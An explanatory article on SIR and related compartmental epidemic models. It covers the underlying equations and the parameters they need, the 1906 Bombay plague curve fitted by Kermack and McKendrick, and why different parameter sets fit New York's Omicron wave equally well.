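# SIR and other compartmental epidemic models as forecasting tools, and what it costs to need their parameters in advance

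## The SIR equations and how a forecast is made from them

A compartmental model divides a population into groups, called compartments, and gives the rates at which people move between them. Epidemiologists use such models to study how infections spread and, often, to forecast how many people will fall ill and when. The best known is the SIR model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. Its groups are the susceptible (S), who can still catch the disease, the infectious (I), who have it and can pass it on, and the removed (R), who have recovered with immunity or died. Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, trace the mathematical treatment of disease further back, to Bernoulli's eighteenth-century calculation of how much smallpox inoculation lengthened life and to Ronald Ross's equations for malaria. Later modellers have mostly added groups to the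 SIR model for age, place, vaccination or hospital care, and a few have applied its equations to computer worms, new consumer products and social networks.

The equations are short and a laptop can solve them instantly, but their inputs must come from another source. Forecasters usually need these inputs early in an outbreak, when data are scarce and a forecast is most useful.

### The three equations

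Let s, i and r stand for the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and removed. Then

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

where ds/dt means the rate at which s changes over time, here per day.

The term βsi is the flow of new infections. The transmission rate, β, is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It equals the number of people that person meets per day times the chance that a meeting passes on the infection, so ten meetings a day with a 4% chance each give β = 0.4. When only a share s of the population is susceptible, each infectious person causes βs infections a day, and all infectious people together cause βsi. Newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the infectious group, so the term has a minus sign in the equation for s and a plus sign in the equation for i.

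The term γi is the rate at which people leave the infectious group by recovering or dying. The removal rate γ is the daily rate per infectious person, and 1/γ is the average infectious period. If γ = 0.2, about a fifth of the infectious group leaves each day, and the average infectious period is five days.

In this field, r can mean either the removed share, as in dr/dt, or the early growth rate. Below, r always means the early growth rate, and the removed share is written out in words.

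The SIR equations assume that people mix evenly, so that anyone is as likely to meet a stranger across town as a member of their own household. They also assume that β and γ stay constant, that recovery brings lasting immunity, and that the population is closed, with no births, no deaths from other causes and no travel in or out. In *Bayesian workflow for disease transmission modeling in Stan*, Grinsztajn, Semenova and colleagues (2020) add that people become infectious the moment they catch the disease, and that the population is large enough that fractions of a person do not matter. They think the model is best suited to large epidemics that end fairly quickly.

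A constant γ also makes the chance of recovering today the same for someone who fell ill yesterday as for someone who fell ill last week. With γ = 0.2 per day, 37% of people are still infectious after five days and 14% after ten, a longer tail than most real infections have. Modellers can correct this fairly easily by splitting the infectious group into two stages that people pass through in turn. A constant β is harder to correct, because people change their behaviour when they hear about an epidemic, and nobody knows in advance by how much.

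### What follows from β and γ

At the start of an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the equation for the infectious share reduces to di/dt ≈ (β − γ)i. Anything that changes in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Here the rate is

r = β − γ

and the number of infectious people doubles every ln 2 / r days, or about 0.69 divided by r.

One infectious person causes β infections a day for 1/γ days on average. Multiplying the two gives the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population:

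R0 = β/γ

R0 alone does not determine how fast an epidemic grows. A disease with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day has an R0 of 2, and so does one with β = 0.04 and γ = 0.02, but infections double every three and a half days with the first and every five weeks with the second.

Infections rise as long as βs is larger than γ, which is the same as saying that R0 × s is larger than 1. They stop rising when

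s = 1/R0

No intervention is needed for this. The infectious simply meet too many people who have already had the disease.

To find how high the peak is, divide the equation for i by the equation for s. Time drops out, leaving

di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0 s)

Integrating from the start of the outbreak, where s is nearly 1 and i nearly 0, gives

i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0

and putting in s = 1/R0 gives the largest share of the population that is infectious at once:

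peak prevalence = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

Prevalence, i in the model, is the number or share of people infected at a given moment. Incidence, βsi in the equations, is the number of new infections per unit of time. The daily figures that health agencies announce are incidence. The two are easy to confuse, and *Spread of variants of epidemic disease based on the microscopic numerical simulations* (2021) includes a warning about this.

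The epidemic is over when i is back at zero. Set i = 0 in the formula above and write z for the share of people who have caught the disease by then, so that s = 1 − z. Rearranging gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

With z on both sides there is no neat solution, but a pocket calculator will do. Faris (2021), in *The SIR model of an epidemic*, suggests starting with 1 − 1/R0, putting it into the right-hand side, putting the result back in, and carrying on until the answer stops moving. For R0 = 2 the sequence runs 0.50, 0.63, 0.72, 0.76, 0.78 and creeps up to 0.80. Faris works out three cases:

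| R0 | Still susceptible at the peak | Infectious at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% | 94% |
| 6 | 17% | 53% | 99.7% |

When R0 = 2, infections start to fall once half the population has caught the disease, but another 30% of the population catches it after that because so many people are infectious at the peak. In an outbreak that starts with almost everyone susceptible, R0 determines the epidemic's size, while its timing depends on the individual values of β and γ, so the table doesn't include times.

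### A city of a million

Take a city of 1,000,000 people. On the first morning 100 are infectious and everyone else is susceptible. Let β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day.

During the first day, 0.4 × 100 × 0.9999 ≈ 40 people become infected and 0.2 × 100 = 20 recover or die. The next morning, 120 people are infectious, 999,860 are susceptible and 20 are removed.

During the second day there are 0.4 × 120 × 0.99986 = 48 new infections and 0.2 × 120 = 24 removals. That leaves 144 infectious, 999,812 susceptible and 44 removed.

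A spreadsheet can repeat these steps to the end of the epidemic, but one-day steps slightly underestimate growth. In the equations, people start infecting others as soon as they are infected, and a calculation that updates once a day misses the infections they cause that same day. With continuous compounding, a growth rate of r = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 gives 22% growth a day instead of 20%, and 149 infectious people after two days instead of 144. The doubling time is 0.69 / 0.2, or about 3.5 days.

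R0 is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. Prevalence therefore peaks when 500,000 people are still susceptible, around day 45, with about 153,000 people (15% of the city) infectious. Incidence peaks about four days earlier, at about 35,000 new infections a day. By the end of the epidemic, roughly 797,000 people (80%) have had the disease.

Extrapolating the early doubling rate to day 45 gives a forecast of about 810,000 infectious people, more than five times the model's figure. The two forecasts nearly match for the first few weeks, and they diverge only because the model accounts for the shrinking number of people left to infect.

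### What the forecaster has to supply

To do this for a real city, somebody has to come up with:

- the transmission rate, β
- the removal rate, γ
- the number of people infectious at the start
- the share of the population susceptible at the start
- the reporting fraction, meaning the share of infections that appear in the data

An error in the initial number of infectious people has little effect on the forecast. If 50 people were infectious instead of 100, the whole curve would arrive one doubling time (three and a half days) later and be otherwise almost unchanged.

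The starting susceptible share matters far more. Suppose an earlier wave had left 40% of the city immune. With the same β and γ, infections now grow at 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.04 a day and take about 17 days to double. The peak is about 9,000 infectious people instead of 153,000, and 188,000 people catch the disease in all. If more than half the city were immune, R0 × s would be below 1 and there would be no epidemic. An error of ten or twenty percentage points in the susceptible share can change the forecast from a large epidemic to almost none, and at the start of an outbreak that share may be a guess.

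The reporting fraction links the model to the observed data. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) treat confirmed cases, hospital admissions and deaths each as a fraction of each day's new infections, spread over the days it takes for a test, an admission or a death to follow. If the city records a quarter of its infections without delay, it sees 10 cases on the first day and 12 on the second. Recorded cases grow at the same rate as infections, but a forecaster who assumes they include every infection will count many people who have already had the disease as still susceptible.

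Models with more compartments need more parameters. The SEIR model adds an exposed group (E), people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on, so it also needs the average length of this latent period. Adding the group mostly affects timing. According to *The approximately universal shapes of epidemic curves in the Susceptible-Exposed-Infectious-Recovered (SEIR) model*, the curves keep nearly the same shape but stretch in time by a factor of one plus the ratio of the latent period to the infectious period, so a five-day latent period would make the city's epidemic last about twice as long. The SIRS model lets removed people become susceptible again as their immunity wanes, so the infection can settle at a lasting level instead of dying out as it does in the SIR model. The SIRS model can also produce repeated waves, but Rubin, Bushman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seasonal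 forcing and waning immunity drive the sub-annual periodicity* that each wave in the classical version is smaller than the one before, unlike the waves in the first years of COVID-19.

### Borrowing some values and fitting the rest

Hamelin, Iggidr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability and Observability in Epidemiological Models*, describe the routine many papers follow. The modeller proposes a model, takes some parameters from the literature, and estimates the others by fitting the model to data from the outbreak.

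γ is a natural one to borrow, because it can come from following individual patients and need not come from the epidemic curve. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, shows what it buys. Combining r = β − γ with R0 = β/γ gives R0 = 1 + r/γ, so a growth rate read off the case counts and an infectious period from elsewhere are enough to get R0. The answer is then only as good as the borrowed number. Growth of 0.2 a day means an R0 of 2 if people are infectious for five days and an R0 of 3 if they are infectious for ten, and in the table above that is the difference between 15% and 30% of the population being ill at once.

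Least squares is one of two standard methods for fitting the model. A computer runs the model with trial values of β and γ, squares the difference between the modelled and observed figures for each day, and adds up the squares. It repeats this with other values until the total is as small as possible. The method is simple, but it treats a miss of 50 cases as equally serious on a day with 60 cases and on a day with 6,000, and on its own it doesn't show how far off the estimates might be.

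Maximum likelihood begins with an assumption about the noise, for instance that each day's count scatters around the model's figure according to a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. The modeller then looks for the parameter values that make the observed counts most probable. This gives a margin of error, but it is trustworthy only if the assumption about noise is right. Ma simulated 400 epidemics with a known growth rate and fitted a logistic curve, a simple S-shaped formula, to the running total of cases in each. The intervals contained the true growth rate 43% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Ma attributes this to the fitting method, which treated the randomness of transmission as counting error.

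Hamelin and colleagues warn that the whole routine is "not always safe", since quite different parameter values can sometimes fit the same data.

A forecaster can use Bayesian statistics to combine existing knowledge about a parameter with the outbreak data, instead of fixing the parameter or estimating it from the data alone. Each parameter starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses how plausible the forecaster thinks each value is before looking at the outbreak. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, a new distribution that is usually narrower. Fixing γ at 0.2 is equivalent to using a prior that puts all its probability on 0.2.

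Grinsztajn and colleagues work through the example of a 1978 influenza outbreak in a British boarding school, where 512 of the 763 boys fell ill. The data are the number of boys in bed on each of 14 days, which they treat as prevalence. Their prior for β centres on 2 per day, with values above 4 unlikely. Their prior for γ centres on 0.4 per day and puts most of its weight below 1, meaning an illness of more than a day. Before fitting the model, they ran it on parameter values drawn from these priors to see whether the resulting epidemics looked possible. Some epidemics infected nearly the whole school and others died out, a range they judged wide enough.

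The fitted values were β = 1.73 and γ = 0.54, giving an R0 of 3.2 (95% range 2.7 to 3.9) and an average infectious period of 1.8 days. The general description of influenza given beforehand was an R0 typically between 1 and 2 and a recovery time of about a week. The data could move the estimates this far from that description because the priors were loose and the record covered the whole outbreak. Fixing γ at one-seventh to match that recovery time would have ruled out the best fit. A forecaster halfway up the epidemic curve has less data and has to rely more on the prior.

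Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, show the forecasting routine in a health department, using Michigan's COVID-19 figures for the six weeks before April 5, 2021. Their model is an SEIR model under another name. They fixed the delay from a reported case to a hospital admission at 6 days and to a death at 15. They let the infectious period range from 5 to 10 days, the latent period from 4 to 8, and the share of people infectious at the start from one in a million to one in a hundred. They drew 500 combinations from these ranges and, for each one, fitted β and three other quantities by maximum likelihood. One of the three was the population at risk multiplied by the reporting fraction, because they could not estimate the two separately from case counts. They then discarded the combinations that fitted badly and ran the model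 forward four weeks with the rest.

The median result was 14,200 reported cases a day, with a 95% range of 4,600 to 30,700. All the runs fitted the previous six weeks reasonably well, but cases were still climbing steeply in some, while the epidemic had already burned out in others. The range reflects only uncertainty about the parameters and assumes that β stayed constant. When Brouwer and colleagues later compared the model with the cases, admissions and deaths that Michigan reported, the run that matched was one in which β fell by 45% on April 5.

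The modellers had carefully distinguished their output, a scenario projection of what would happen under stated assumptions, from a forecast of what will probably happen. They called mechanistic models, which represent how transmission works, "notoriously poor at forecasting". The distinction is fair, but a health department deciding in early April how many beds to staff needs a forecast, and will tend to read the projection as one whatever its label.

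## Plague in Bombay, 1906: the first famous fit

The best-known early test of the SIR model comes from the paper that introduced it, *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (Kermack and McKendrick, 1927). Kermack and McKendrick wanted to know why epidemics end while many people remain uninfected. The common explanations were that no susceptible people were left or that the germ had weakened. Their equations gave a third explanation, that infections start to fall once the number of susceptible people drops below a threshold, even if the germ is as dangerous as ever. To illustrate this, they fitted a curve to the weekly plague deaths on the island of Bombay from December 17, 1905 to July 21, 1906. According to Bacaër (2012), in *The model of Kermack and McKendrick for the plague epidemic in Bombay*, no figure appears more often in books on mathematical epidemiology.

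Most of the 1927 paper deals with a broader model than SIR. *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) describes it as "a rather general model", in which a person's infectiousness and chance of removal can change as the illness goes on. The SIR equations are the special case in which both stay constant, and Kermack and McKendrick used that case for Bombay.

### The deaths

A commission investigating plague in India collected the figures and described its methods in *The Epidemiological Observations Made by the Commission in Bombay City*. It had unusually good records. Health department staff looked out for funeral parties and wrote the dead person's details on a slip. The family had to give a copy to a clerk at the cemetery before burying or burning the body. Some relatives still attributed plague deaths to another disease, and the registrars caught only some of those cases.

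Plague killed 8 people in the first of the 31 weeks and 779 in the last week of March. Weekly deaths then fell to 695, rose to 925 in the week of April 22–28, and dropped to 24 by the 31st week.

Kermack and McKendrick took these deaths as the rate at which people left the infectious group, dr/dt in the SIR equations. Few patients recovered. The commission counted 11,010 deaths among 12,245 reported cases.

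### From the equations to a curve

Kermack and McKendrick wanted a formula for deaths over time, and the SIR equations do not give one. Write Z for the number of people removed so far, and S0 and I0 for the numbers susceptible and infectious at the start. Dividing the equation for the susceptible by the equation for the removed eliminates time and gives

S = S0 exp(−R0 Z/S0)

Everyone who is neither susceptible nor removed is infectious, so

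dZ/dt = γ(S0 + I0 − S0 exp(−R0 Z/S0) − Z)

The exponential prevents a simple solution. Kermack and McKendrick replaced it with the first three terms of its series, using exp(−u) ≈ 1 − u + u²/2, which is accurate when u is small. That leaves

dZ/dt ≈ γ(I0 + (R0 − 1)Z − R0² Z²/(2S0))

The squared term has to stay, because without it the epidemic would grow forever. This version does have an exact solution. Z follows an S-shaped curve, and the weekly deaths follow a symmetrical bell:

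deaths per week = A sech²(Bt − C)

Here sech x means 2/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which equals 1 when x is 0 and shrinks towards 0 on either side. For Bombay, with t in weeks, Kermack and McKendrick used

890 sech²(0.2t − 3.4)

The peak is 890 deaths a week, it comes at week 3.4/0.2 = 17, and the 0.2 sets how narrow the bell is.

The approximation works only if R0 Z/S0 stays small, so using it meant assuming from the start that only a small share of the susceptible people would catch the disease.

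If December 17–23 is week 1, the curve gives 374 deaths for both March 4–10 and May 13–19, when 387 and 404 people died. The fit is worst near the peak. The curve's single peak of 890 deaths falls in the week of the dip, when 695 people died, and two weeks later it gives 761 deaths against an actual 925. The whole curve adds up to 8,900 deaths, and the 31 weekly counts add up to 8,859.

Kermack and McKendrick claimed only that the curve "conforms roughly to the observed figures" and said that readers should not deduce the actual values of the constants from it. In their note to the chart, they treated the human deaths as a reflection of an epidemic among rats and listed the assumptions their equations then required: all the rats were equally susceptible and equally exposed, the rates stayed constant through each rat's illness, every rat died or became immune, and fleas were so plentiful that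 plague spread as if by contact. They wrote that none of these assumptions was strictly true. A few pages later they gave equations for diseases that pass through an intermediate host, with plague as an example, but they did not apply them to the Bombay data.

### Three numbers for four unknowns

Bacaër worked out the constants anyway, to see whether they made sense. The curve gives only three numbers (890, 0.2 and 3.4), but the model has four unknowns: the transmission rate β, the removal rate γ, and the initial numbers of susceptible and infectious people. So one of the four has to come from another source.

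At t = 0 the formula gives 890 sech²(3.4), or about 4 deaths a week. In the model, this rate equals γ times the number of infectious people. If one person was infectious at the start, γ must be about 4 a week, which makes the average infectious period less than two days. If two people were infectious, γ is half as large and the period twice as long.

The early growth rate is twice 0.2, or 0.4 a week, so deaths double about every 12 days. R0 then follows from 1 + r/γ, and the height of the peak gives the number susceptible. Bacaër tried one, two and three initial infections:

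| Infectious at the start | Susceptible at the start | Infectious period | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,000 | 1.6 days | 1.09 |
| 2 | 35,000 | 3.0 days | 1.17 |
| 3 | 28,000 | 4.3 days | 1.24 |

Working by hand from the printed formula gives slightly different values, such as 53,000 people and 1.8 days in the first row. All three rows give nearly the same epidemic, with deaths growing at a rate of about 0.4 per week at first and peaking at around 900 a week. Yet the first row has twice as many susceptible people as the last, and one extra infected person in December accounts for most of that difference.

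*Observability, Identifiability and Epidemiology* (2020) used modern computing to fit the full SIR equations to the same deaths without the approximation, but it still classes Bombay as a case where the data cannot determine the parameters. In theory, perfect data would determine the starting numbers and γ, because the exact curve is slightly lopsided in a way that depends on R0. That lopsidedness is hard to see in weekly counts that dip by 84 deaths before the peak.

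### Putting in the real city

The census of February 1906, which counted 977,822 people in Bombay, can supply the missing number. If all of them were susceptible, the curve implies that about a twentieth of one person was infectious at the start, that the infectious period lasted just under two hours, and that R0 was 1.005. With that many susceptible people, R0 has to be barely above 1 to keep deaths near 900 a week, and the infectious period then has to be this short to match how fast deaths rose.

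The length of the illness is another candidate for the infectious period. The commission put it at about five and a half days in fatal cases, the average of 3.6 days from its case cards and 7.5 days from hospital patients. That gives a reasonable-looking R0 of about 1.3, but it also implies that only some 24,000 people were susceptible, so the other 97% of the city would have had to be immune already.

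A forecaster who checked only the infectious period and R0 would have missed the problem with the second version's population, which determines how many people will die.

All of these values have a more basic problem. The commission concluded that the human epidemic was due entirely to plague among the rats, so β, the rate at which one infectious person infects others, does not describe how people in Bombay caught plague. Treating the curve as a rat epidemic, as Kermack and McKendrick did, avoids this problem but adds an unknown, the number of human deaths per rat death, which can't be determined from the chart either.

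### Why the deaths fell

The commission examined more than 100,000 rats over the year and found nearly 18,000 with plague. The disease peaked first in brown rats, about ten days later in the black rats that lived in people's houses, and 10 to 14 days after that in people. The second delay fits the combined time for a flea to leave a dead rat and bite a person (three days), the incubation period (three days) and the illness itself. Counting infected rats would have warned the city of human cases in advance, without any equations.

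Its later paper, *On the Seasonal Prevalence of Plague in India*, deals with the decline. In Bombay, plague usually began to rise in January, reached its maximum in March and returned to its ordinary level by the middle of May. The 1906 epidemic ran a little late. Deaths started to fall soon after the average temperature passed 80°F (27°C), and experiments showed why heat might matter. In January and February 1907, fleas passed plague to guinea pigs in 21 of 25 trials at about 75°F, but in only 8 of 25 in a room heated to 85–90°F. Fleas also stayed infective for 15 days in cold weather and 7 in hot weather. Rats carried fewer fleas outside the plague season, about three each in the autumn against nearly seven in April.

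The loss of susceptible hosts did play some part in the decline, but the hosts were rats. During the 1906 plague season, 16 of 29 Bombay rats exposed to infected fleas caught the disease. After the season, in a room cooled to a temperature that suited transmission, only 13 of 46 did, which suggests that many of the survivors were immune. The commission also found that some epidemics elsewhere ended while the weather was still ideal for plague, and concluded that something besides temperature must have stopped them. It named heat, the shortage of fleas and the loss of susceptible rats as causes of decline, but did not claim that all three acted every time. Between seasons, the rats bred a new generation that could catch plague.

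Some of Kermack and McKendrick's idea therefore still holds for rats. But their model for Bombay has constant rates, so it leaves out seasons. Bacaër concludes that the 1906 epidemic was "driven by seasonality" and is a bad example of one that stopped because too few susceptible people remained. He instead modeled rats and fleas under conditions that change over the year.

The old curve fitted so well because its three numbers set the height, width and date of a bell, and weekly deaths that rise and fall once, for whatever reason, usually lie close to some bell. Hot weather can produce that shape as easily as a shortage of susceptible people can. The good match in March and May is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism, and Bacaër's table shows that it is weak evidence for the parameters too.

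### The forecast for 1907

Kermack and McKendrick made no forecast. They wrote 21 years after the epidemic and had the whole record. But suppose a health officer in the summer of 1906 had known the model and believed the first row of Bacaër's table.

That row starts with 57,000 susceptible people and puts the threshold at 57,000/1.09, or about 52,000. The final-size equation predicts that 16% of the 57,000 catch plague, which leaves roughly 48,000 susceptible and lowers the average number of new infections per case to 0.92. New cases would then cause short chains of infection that die out. The officer would have forecast no epidemic for the following spring and might have sent the extra staff home.

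In January and February 1907 plague was rising steadily again in both rats and people. Bacaër notes that the epidemics followed the same seasonal pattern every year from 1897 until at least 1911. Someone with no model who expected the next year to resemble the last ten would have made a much better forecast.

Adding births and migration to the model could let plague return, but it would not explain why plague returned each January or why the season differed from city to city. About 4,400 new susceptible people would bring the first row back up to its threshold, and a city of nearly a million might gain them within a year. But the season ran from August to December in Belgaum, which had a mild climate, and from March to May in Lahore, where the summer was very hot. The commission thought epidemics needed moderate temperatures, plenty of fleas and enough susceptible rats, which at least implies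 that cities with different climates will have different plague seasons.

Modellers still use the Bombay deaths to test new methods. *Comparative study of Bayesian and Frequentist methods for epidemic forecasting* (2025) fits them with an SEIR model that has an added group for deaths. It dates the outbreak to 1896–97 and puts the population at around 100,000. But the peak it reports, 925 deaths in the nineteenth interval, is the figure for April 22–28, 1906, when the city had almost ten times that many people. The size of the fitted peak would not have revealed the mistake, because Bacaër's two values for the number of susceptible people, 28,000 and 57,000, produce much the same peak.

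## New York's Omicron wave: one curve, very different parameters

Kermack and McKendrick had 31 weekly counts from Bombay. For New York City's Omicron wave of COVID-19, in the winter of 2021–22, modellers have daily counts from mass testing and weekly estimates of how many cases were Omicron. Yet an SIR model fits that wave about equally well whether people stay infectious for three days or for twenty-six. The model has the virus infecting three-fifths of the city with the shorter period and nearly everyone with the longer one. Better records only partly reduce this uncertainty, because it comes partly from the equations.

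### Two cities with the same early cases

The city in the earlier example has a million people, 100 of them infectious on the first morning, with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2 per day. A second city is the same except that β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1. An infectious person in the second city infects fewer people each day but stays infectious for ten days on average instead of five.

Infections initially grow at 0.2 a day in both cities, but R0 is 2 in the city with a five-day infectious period and 3 in the city with a ten-day one, so prevalence peaks at 15% in the first and 30% in the second. Any β and γ with β − γ = 0.2 would give the same early growth, whether β = 0.21 and γ = 0.01 (an R0 of 21) or β = 2.2 and γ = 2 (an R0 of 1.1).

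On the first day, 40 people catch the disease in the five-day city and 30 in the ten-day city. A health officer could work out β from this if they knew that exactly 100 people were infectious that morning and that testing caught every infection, but real health officers know neither. If the five-day city records a quarter of its infections and the ten-day city a third, both record 10 cases on the first day and 12 on the second. On day 20, the five-day city records about 530 cases and the ten-day city about 536, and chance alone would move a count of that size by about 20. The five-day city then peaks around day 45, and the ten-day city peaks around day 50 with twice as many people infectious.

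### What perfect data would settle

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noise-free data would determine it uniquely, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data available determine it closely enough to be useful. A structurally identifiable parameter may not be practically identifiable.

Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, prove that R0 is structurally identifiable. At the start of an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − γ. At the end, only a share s∞ of the population is still susceptible, so each infectious person infects βs∞ people a day and cases shrink at the rate γ − βs∞. Dividing the decay rate by the growth rate gives

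decay rate / growth rate = (1 − R0 s∞)/(R0 − 1)

The infectious period cancels out of the ratio. The final-size equation determines s∞ from R0, so the ratio depends on R0 alone, and Shayak and colleagues show that each value of R0 gives a different ratio. Once R0 is known, γ follows from r = γ(R0 − 1).

Cases eventually fall at a rate of 0.119 a day in the five-day city and 0.082 in the ten-day city, so the ratios of decay to growth are 0.59 and 0.41. An unknown reporting fraction doesn't affect these ratios, because recording a quarter of all infections throughout leaves the growth and decay rates unchanged. But the proof assumes that everyone was susceptible at the start and that β stayed constant throughout. It also requires the decay rate, which can be measured only after the peak, and a forecaster wants the answer before then.

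### Before the peak

Melikechi and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a city of ten million, starting from one case, with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07, which give an R0 of 3. They chose these values to resemble New York before its lockdown in March 2020. They added random noise to the daily infections, fitted β and γ by maximum likelihood, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each fit used the data up to the peak, around day 120, when more than half the city had already caught the disease. They gave the fitting procedure the correct starting numbers and reporting fraction.

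The estimates of R0 ranged from 1.88 to 5.01. The estimates of β and γ varied together, so β − γ stayed close to its true value of 0.14. The estimated infectious period ranged from roughly 6 to 29 days, when the true one was 14. But the noise was large, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 infections every day. It swamped the counts for the first 80 days, so cleaner early data would probably narrow the range of estimates.

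Melikechi and colleagues then worked out how slowly nearby parameter sets separate. If β and γ both rise by a small amount h, the share of the population still susceptible changes by about

(h/r)(eʳᵗ − 1) i₀

where i₀ is the share infectious at the start. Of all the changes to β and γ of the same overall size, this one moves the epidemic curve the least. The approximation holds until about 80% of the way to the peak. For the two example cities, h is 0.1, r is 0.2 and i₀ is 0.0001, so on day 20 the gap is about 0.27% of the population, or 2,700 people. The gap grows as fast as the epidemic does. It therefore stays at about a quarter of the infections so far, and a different reporting fraction can imitate a constant proportion like that.

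They also fitted the model to New York's reported cases from February 29 to March 14, 2020. R0 was 1.03 when they assumed that the city recorded 1% of infections, and 3.58 when they assumed 25%. The 1% fit has γ = 19 per day, which makes the average infectious period about 76 minutes, shorter than the two hours that the full census population implies for Bombay. The early growth rate, β − γ, stayed between 0.59 and 0.66 per day across all the assumed reporting fractions. Even this rate may not describe the spread of the virus, because it means that cases doubled in little more than a day while the city was rapidly expanding its testing.

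In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) studied what a forecaster can learn during a simulated SIR outbreak. After each day's data, they calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity had become. The growth rate became clear first. By the peak, the true values of the growth rate, the peak date and the peak height were each more than 20 times as probable as at the outset. R0 and the final size were still poorly known, and β was known least well. Testing on 40 occasions before the peak instead of 10 made little difference.

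This helps with forecasting more than with explaining the wave, although knowing the peak by the time it arrives is of little use as a forecast. It also makes interventions hard to plan. Closing schools lowers β and isolating patients raises γ, and two parameter sets that match the same cases can imply quite different effects for either measure.

### 84 days in New York

Shayak and colleagues chose the Omicron wave because it was short and the data were unusually good. They used daily Omicron cases from November 28, 2021 to February 19, 2022, smoothed over seven days. For each infectious period from 2 to 30 days, they used least squares to find the best-fitting R0, starting prevalence and scale. The scale is the number of cases the city would have recorded if everyone had caught the virus.

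The misfit hardly changed across this range, staying at about 6%. It dipped slightly at 2.9 days and again at 25.6 days:

| | Three-day fit | 26-day fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average infectious period | 2.9 days | 25.6 days |
| R0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| Misfit | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Infectious at the peak | 6% | 51% |
| Infected by the end | 59% | 99.6% |
| Final decay rate per day | 0.130 | 0.038 |

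The two curves look almost identical on a chart. The model assumes that all of New York's roughly 8.8 million people were susceptible. Under that assumption, the three-day fit implies about 5.2 million infections, of which the city recorded about one in five, and the 26-day fit implies nearly 8.8 million, of which it recorded about one in eight.

The 26-day fit is slightly better, so a modeller who chose parameters by fit alone would conclude that half the city was infectious on the same day. We can reject that result only because of what we know about COVID-19.

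The curves separate only in the tail, where cases eventually halve every five days in the three-day fit and every eighteen in the 26-day fit. Shayak and colleagues tried to use this difference. They plotted the real cases on a logarithmic scale, where steady growth and decay appear as straight lines, and read off a growth rate of 0.2475 a day and a decay rate of 0.087. Their formulas convert these rates to an R0 of 3.5 and an infectious period of 10.1 days, a third pair of estimates from the same 84 numbers. Even the growth rate differs from that of the fits, which suggests that either β or the amount of testing changed during the wave.

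The tail is weak evidence in any case. Daily cases there were a few thousand or fewer, against more than 42,000 at the peak, so least squares gives them almost no weight. By February, a related variant, BA.2, was also starting to replace the one that caused the wave.

London's Omicron cases gave a similar result, with infectious periods of 1.9 and 29.1 days fitting about equally well. The problem also occurs in noise-free data. Shayak and colleagues generated an epidemic with an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of 7 days, then fitted it with the infectious period fixed at 20 days. The fitted curve was off by 1.2%, but its R0 was 3.8.

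They also prove that for any outbreak and any R0 above 1, some SIR curve has the same total number of cases, average date and spread around that date. Changing the infectious period stretches the curve in time, and changing the scale stretches it upwards. This is why the Bombay curve alone could not determine R0. Splitting the population into more groups makes the problem worse. A model with 30 groups has 900 transmission numbers, one for each pairing of groups, and far more ways to match the same three figures.

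### Immunity and missing cases

Both New York fits assume that everyone was susceptible in November 2021, when many New Yorkers had already had COVID-19 or a vaccine. Bergström, Favero and Britton (2025), in *Identifiability in epidemic models with prior immunity and under-reporting*, show that relaxing this assumption causes trouble that perfect data cannot cure. They treat γ as known and look at three unknowns, which are β, the reporting fraction p, and the share of people immune at the start, π. Two sets of values give exactly the same reported cases on every day of the epidemic if they agree on both

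β/p and β(1 − π)

and start with the same number of reported infectious people.

In the five-day city, β is 0.4, nobody is immune and the city records a quarter of infections. In a second city, β is 0.8, half the people are immune, the city records half of infections, and 50 people are infectious on the first morning instead of 100. R0 is 2 in the first city and 4 in the second. About 797,000 people catch the disease in the first and about half as many in the second, yet both cities record about 199,000 cases, with the same number on each day. A forecaster who only wants next month's case count can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal if immunity wanes, because the whole population can then catch a disease with an R0 of 4.

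In their own example β is 1.9, γ is 1, the reporting fraction is 40% and 30% of people are immune. A modeller who assumed no immunity would match the same cases with an R0 of 1.33 instead of 1.9 and a reporting fraction of 28%. (The paper prints 1.14 and 24%, which satisfy only one of its two conditions.)

*Identifiability and Observability Analysis for Epidemiological Models* (2025) describes a similar limit. If modellers see an unknown share of infections and do not know how many people were susceptible at the start, perfect data determine only γ and combinations of the other quantities, such as β divided by the share they see. Virus levels in wastewater rise with infections in some unknown way, and according to *Structural functional identifiability of unknown differential equation observation maps* (2026), perfect wastewater data would determine γ but not β. In practice, New York's case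 counts did not settle even the infectious period, 1/γ.

### Adding a latent period

The latent period in the SEIR model adds another unknown. Sauer, Berry and colleagues, in *Identifiability of infection model parameters early in an epidemic*, start from a formula that links R0 to the early growth rate r, the average latent period L and the average infectious period D. It can be written

R0 = (1 + rL)(1 + rD)

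Early case counts reveal only the epidemic's growth rate, r. If r is 0.2 a day and the infectious period is five days, R0 is 2 with no latent period and 3.2 with a latent period of three days. Sauer and colleagues conclude that before the peak a modeller must already know two of the three SEIR parameters to find the third.

They tested this on a simulated 100-day epidemic, fitting it from 1,000 different starting guesses. With data from days 50 to 100, more than 95% of the fits came within 0.1% of the true parameters. With data from days 0 to 50, the estimates varied widely. A Bayesian method did no better on the early data.

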